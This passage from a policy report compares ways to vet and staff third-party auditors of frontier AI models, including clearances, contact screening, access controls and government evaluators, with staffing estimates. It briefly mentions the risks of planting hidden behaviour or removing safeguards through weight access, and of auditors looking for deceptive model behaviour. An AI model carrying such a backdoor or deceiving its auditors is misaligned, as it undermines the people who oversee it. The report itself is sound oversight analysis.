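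Interim clearances can save several months, and one interviewee said the Defense Department had begun to issue them in days or weeks. But agencies disagree about what people with interim clearances may do, and some impose so many restrictions that the clearance is hardly useful. Drug use in the year before an application often disqualifies the applicant. Agencies differ on older use: some tolerate almost none, while others discount anything from several years ago. Applicants may not be able to find out in advance which approach will apply to them.

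The report mainly recommends clearing people before they are needed, through a national AI reserve corps whose members would keep their ordinary jobs, train together and wait to be called up. It also suggests a faster track for AI security specialists, more consistent treatment of past drug use, and waivers when an agency shows in writing that it needs a particular person.

Applying these changes to auditors would reduce the shortage but not end it. If nobody left during the wait and clearer drug rules raised the share willing to apply from 50 to 60 percent, the middle estimate would rise from 19 to about 31. LawAI left non-citizens out of its study and recommended further research on them, so its proposals do not address the citizenship requirement, which excludes the most people.

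Defense contractors cannot clear people they don't yet need, but members of a reserve corps would be clearing for a government job. An audit firm could therefore benefit from having several employees who had already been through the clearance process, though a private audit alone would still not give them a need-to-know.

### Who would gain and who would be shut out

Organizations that already employ cleared people would have the clearest advantage. LawAI considers the federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and RAND, the government's most accessible source of AI security staff in the near term, because they already have contracts and a high proportion of cleared citizens. One interviewee said the national laboratories have more AI expertise than people realize. Large defense contractors could also move quickly, and former intelligence officials with some technical background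 would be in demand.

It is unclear how many of them could audit a frontier model. LawAI's interviews indicated that the government has no comprehensive database of cleared AI security professionals. Suppose 100 could learn the work and half of those are free to do it. Adding those 50 to the 19 people from existing audit bodies would give 69 cleared auditors, almost twice the number needed for six teams. The 50 would make up more than 70 percent of the total.

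That would change the field's expertise and incentives. The research centers and laboratories depend on government sponsors, and a defense contractor may hope to sell an AI company's model to the Pentagon. These organizations would know more about protecting secrets than most nonprofits do, but they would have less reason to publish something that upset an agency or a business partner. The people with the most practice at finding deceptive behavior in models would be a minority of auditors.

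Foreign-based firms would be in the worst position. Apollo Research has become a public benefit corporation, a US legal form, so it can probably satisfy the rule that a cleared company must exist under US law. But it would have to build an almost separate American operation with cleared managers, and keep its European staff away from the classified work. Its job advertisements let applicants for every role choose between London and San Francisco, and it could no longer offer that choice for roles that needed a clearance.

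New nonprofits would have trouble finding a sponsor and could also face questions about foreign donors. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, which is good for its independence, but its supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It would have to disclose both relationships to DCSA. Neither looks especially alarming, but METR might have to choose between a US clearance and work that helps other governments understand the same risks.

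If fewer firms qualified, AI companies would have fewer auditors to choose from, and those firms would face less competition on quality or price. Replacing a firm that did poor work or lost its clearance would also be harder.

### Five other designs

The next table repeats the calculation for five alternatives. The number of full teams is based on six people per team. A design needs at least six teams to serve all the companies in the accord at once. In mixed teams, two of the six members have clearances.

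| Design | People: low, middle, high | Full teams: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance for everyone | 3, 19, 90 | 0, 3, 15 |
| Screening by foreign contacts | 27, 86, 214 | 4, 14, 35 |
| Basic checks with strict access controls | 69, 133, 248 | 11, 22, 41 |
| Mixed teams | 6, 54, 234 | 1, 9, 39 |
| UK vetting of London staff | 2, 9, 30 | 0, 1, 5 |
| New government evaluators | 1, 10, 64 | 0, 1, 10 |

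These are the assumptions behind the results, again ordered low, middle and high. Mixed teams do not appear because their estimate combines the estimates for clearances and basic checks.

| Design | Qualified people | Eligible | Willing | Approved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign contacts | 100, 150, 250 | All | 60, 80, 95% | 50, 75, 90% | 90, 95, 100% |
| Access controls | 100, 150, 250 | All | 85, 95, 100% | 85, 95, 99% | 95, 98, 100% |
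| UK vetting | 20, 30, 45 | 40, 60, 85% | 40, 70, 90% | 80, 90, 97% | 60, 80, 90% |
| Government evaluators | 100, 150, 250 | 25, 40, 60% | 10, 25, 50% | 70, 85, 95% | 60, 75, 90% |

The designs differ in what they let auditors see. Screening auditors for foreign contacts and tightening access controls could better protect a developer's own secrets, but neither would give an auditor access to classified information.

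### Screening by foreign contacts

Export-control law already allows organizations to screen employees by their foreign ties instead of their nationality. Under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons and related technical data, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. An organization can rely on a clearance from its own country's government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

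The rule covers unclassified material and is meant for approved organizations abroad that employ people of several nationalities. An American audit firm could therefore borrow its method but could not treat the rule as permission to share controlled data.

Just Security's article proposes something similar for AI companies, with more scrutiny for more sensitive access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something closer to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. Many auditors would fall in the middle group.

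A nationality rule can interrupt an audit, as the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 show. From June 12, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department license to give any foreign person access to the models. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30. An audit firm testing the models at the time would have lost more than two weeks.

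Contact screening would still exclude some loyal people. The engineer with parents in Shanghai speaks to them every week, so a firm that applied the test to all its staff would flag her, even though she is a US citizen, and pass a Danish colleague with no ties to China. According to MacroPolo figures cited by Just Security, 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. The low estimate therefore assumes that only half of applicants pass.

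The law leaves little flexibility for Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for them, so a firm might have to keep them away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model. Separate export rules for commercial technology with military uses have exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, so a firm would have to apply for a license for each person.

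The main loss is that a private employer knows much less than the government. It cannot search intelligence files, and it depends heavily on what the applicant chooses to reveal. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor who disguised his Chinese girlfriend's name on an official form, would probably have lied to an employer too. California law makes a thorough check even harder because it gives the subjects of certain outside background reports the right to request a copy. An investigator who suspects that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service would not want the applicant to see the evidence.

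The national security memorandum of June 2026 may offer a way around this, because it lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that defense and intelligence agencies can give willing AI companies. An agency could check its own files and send the company only a recommendation. Extending this help to audit firms would restore much of the lost protection, but it would also let officials quietly veto an auditor, who might never learn the reason or get a hearing.

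### Controlling what auditors can reach

Another approach focuses less on who the auditors are and more on what they can take away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, sets out such a system. It draws on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in how much access auditors get, but evaluators also took part.

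Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they can send it questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings and may be able to train it further on new data. At the highest level, they have full access to the weights, training data and development records.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to particular risks. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. The ability to change them is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden behavior. Even asking the model ordinary questions carries some risk, since a person can train a copycat model on a large number of answers. The researchers base these ratings on expert judgment and published research, and describe them as indicative.

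The framework bases its recommended controls on the ratings. Auditors who need the weights could work with them inside sealed computing environments that block exports. Companies would log each session, require physical security keys and make login details expire automatically. The framework also includes "security screening of personnel" and suggests that access could depend on an evaluator's clearance or the scope of the test, but does not set a vetting standard.

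The estimate is so high because nearly everyone in the field could work under these rules. The rules would also have stopped or slowed several of the contractors who leaked classified files. However, they cannot prevent an auditor who learns how a company trained its best model from describing the method to a competitor from memory, and a light background check would do little to identify people who might do so.

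The controls also shift power toward the company under audit. The framework makes the developer responsible for all the technical measures. If the developer logs every question an auditor asks, it can see which problems the auditor suspects and prepare an explanation, or adjust the model before the next round. An audit agreement could require the developer's security staff to keep those logs from the people who built the model, but someone independent would have to check that they did.

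### Teams with a few cleared members

Most audit tasks involve no classified information, so only a few members of each team would need clearances. Two seems a sensible minimum, because a single cleared auditor could not discuss a classified result with anyone else on the team. With two in each team of six, the 19 cleared auditors in the middle estimate could support nine teams instead of three. The low estimate would still allow only one team.

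Mixed teams make the best use of scarce clearances, and a firm would lose much less if the government suspended one. The nonprofit in Oakland could keep its Canadian research director in charge of the main audit. But an organization would still need a sponsor, a facility clearance and an acceptable answer to questions about foreign funding, so mixed teams don't help those that can't meet these requirements.

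The team is less able to check its own work because four of its six members cannot see the evidence behind a classified finding. Those four may be the ones who know the model best. If the two cleared members misread a result from the NSA's cyber test, their colleagues cannot correct them. The firm could reduce this risk by asking cleared specialists from another audit firm to review the result, provided the agency agreed that they had a need to know.

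Uncleared members would also handle the developer's secrets without government vetting. Adding contact screening and strict access controls to the design would make up for much of the missing vetting, and the combination is probably the strongest arrangement available under the current citizenship rules.

### UK national security vetting

The British system might suit some people the American one excludes. A government unit, United Kingdom Security Vetting, carries out most of the checks. The two main levels for access to secrets are Security Check and Developed Vetting. A Security Check allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. Developed Vetting is for people who need frequent access to Top Secret material.

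As in the United States, people cannot apply for themselves and need a sponsor. Foreign citizens are not automatically barred, although some posts are only for British nationals. How long a person has lived in Britain usually matters more than citizenship, because investigators need a record to check. They normally expect about five years of residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A German researcher who has worked at Apollo's London office since finishing a British doctorate might qualify, while an American who moved to London last year might not.

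The UK's AI Security Institute would be a natural sponsor because it tests models itself. It assessed 30 of them between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. To sponsor a firm, the institute would presumably need classified work for the firm to do. The middle estimate is nine people, or one full team.

British vetting would not give that team access to US classified information. US agencies share such information with British people through agreements between the two governments, which would not normally cover a private audit for a California company. British vetting could still help with unclassified material under export law, because section 126.18 accepts a clearance from the host government as an alternative to contact screening.

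An American developer would lose some control, because British officials would decide whom to trust and when to withdraw that trust, and they might not tell the developer why. If an auditor in London leaked a model's weights, the developer would have to rely on British courts and police. These risks are modest with a close ally, and smaller than the risks of using unvetted auditors.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

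The government could also do the most sensitive work itself. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) supports a public role of this kind. It compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, the information was sensitive and a few large companies dominated the industry. Private auditors tended to do more where there were many companies and the tests were routine.

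Frontier AI looks more like aviation than accounting on most of these measures. The study therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internals and concern critical risks such as national security. It would leave audits of governance, most security practices and simpler tests to private firms under public supervision. It also suggests requiring clearances for auditors with access to the internals of highly capable models. OpenAI's pilot, by contrast, has let private assessors examine the internals of its models.

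Nine cases are too few to prove much, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the public systems worked better. They assumed that an arrangement is effective when it fits the conditions of its industry. Public involvement also does not guarantee effective oversight, since aviation regulators have at times relied too much on manufacturers.

Staffing would be the immediate problem. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public auditor for a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of employees, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. They based this on the US generative AI industry being worth $25 billion in 2024, and it has grown a good deal since. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had just over 20 staff in 2025, according to LawAI.

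Government evaluators would have to pass much the same strict vetting as cleared private auditors, for less pay. LawAI puts the top rate for outside experts and consultants at about $163,000 a year in 2025, little more than half the bottom of METR's advertised range. The estimate therefore assumes only 25 percent of eligible people would take such a job, which would add about 10 evaluators to the existing staff.

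This design has the strongest protection against leaks. Its evaluators could see classified tests and the developer's secrets together, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. But the design gives up independence from the government. An evaluator who works for an agency cannot easily publish a finding that the agency wants to keep quiet, and a new administration could end the program or redirect it against a company that has fallen out of favor.

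An older law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, might ease the shortage. It lets agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits for up to two years at first, and the lender can keep paying some or all of their salaries. METR could lend staff this way, but Apollo could not, because the law excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations. The borrowed auditors would work for the agency during the loan, so the developer would still need a separate outside auditor to meet its commitment under the White House accord.
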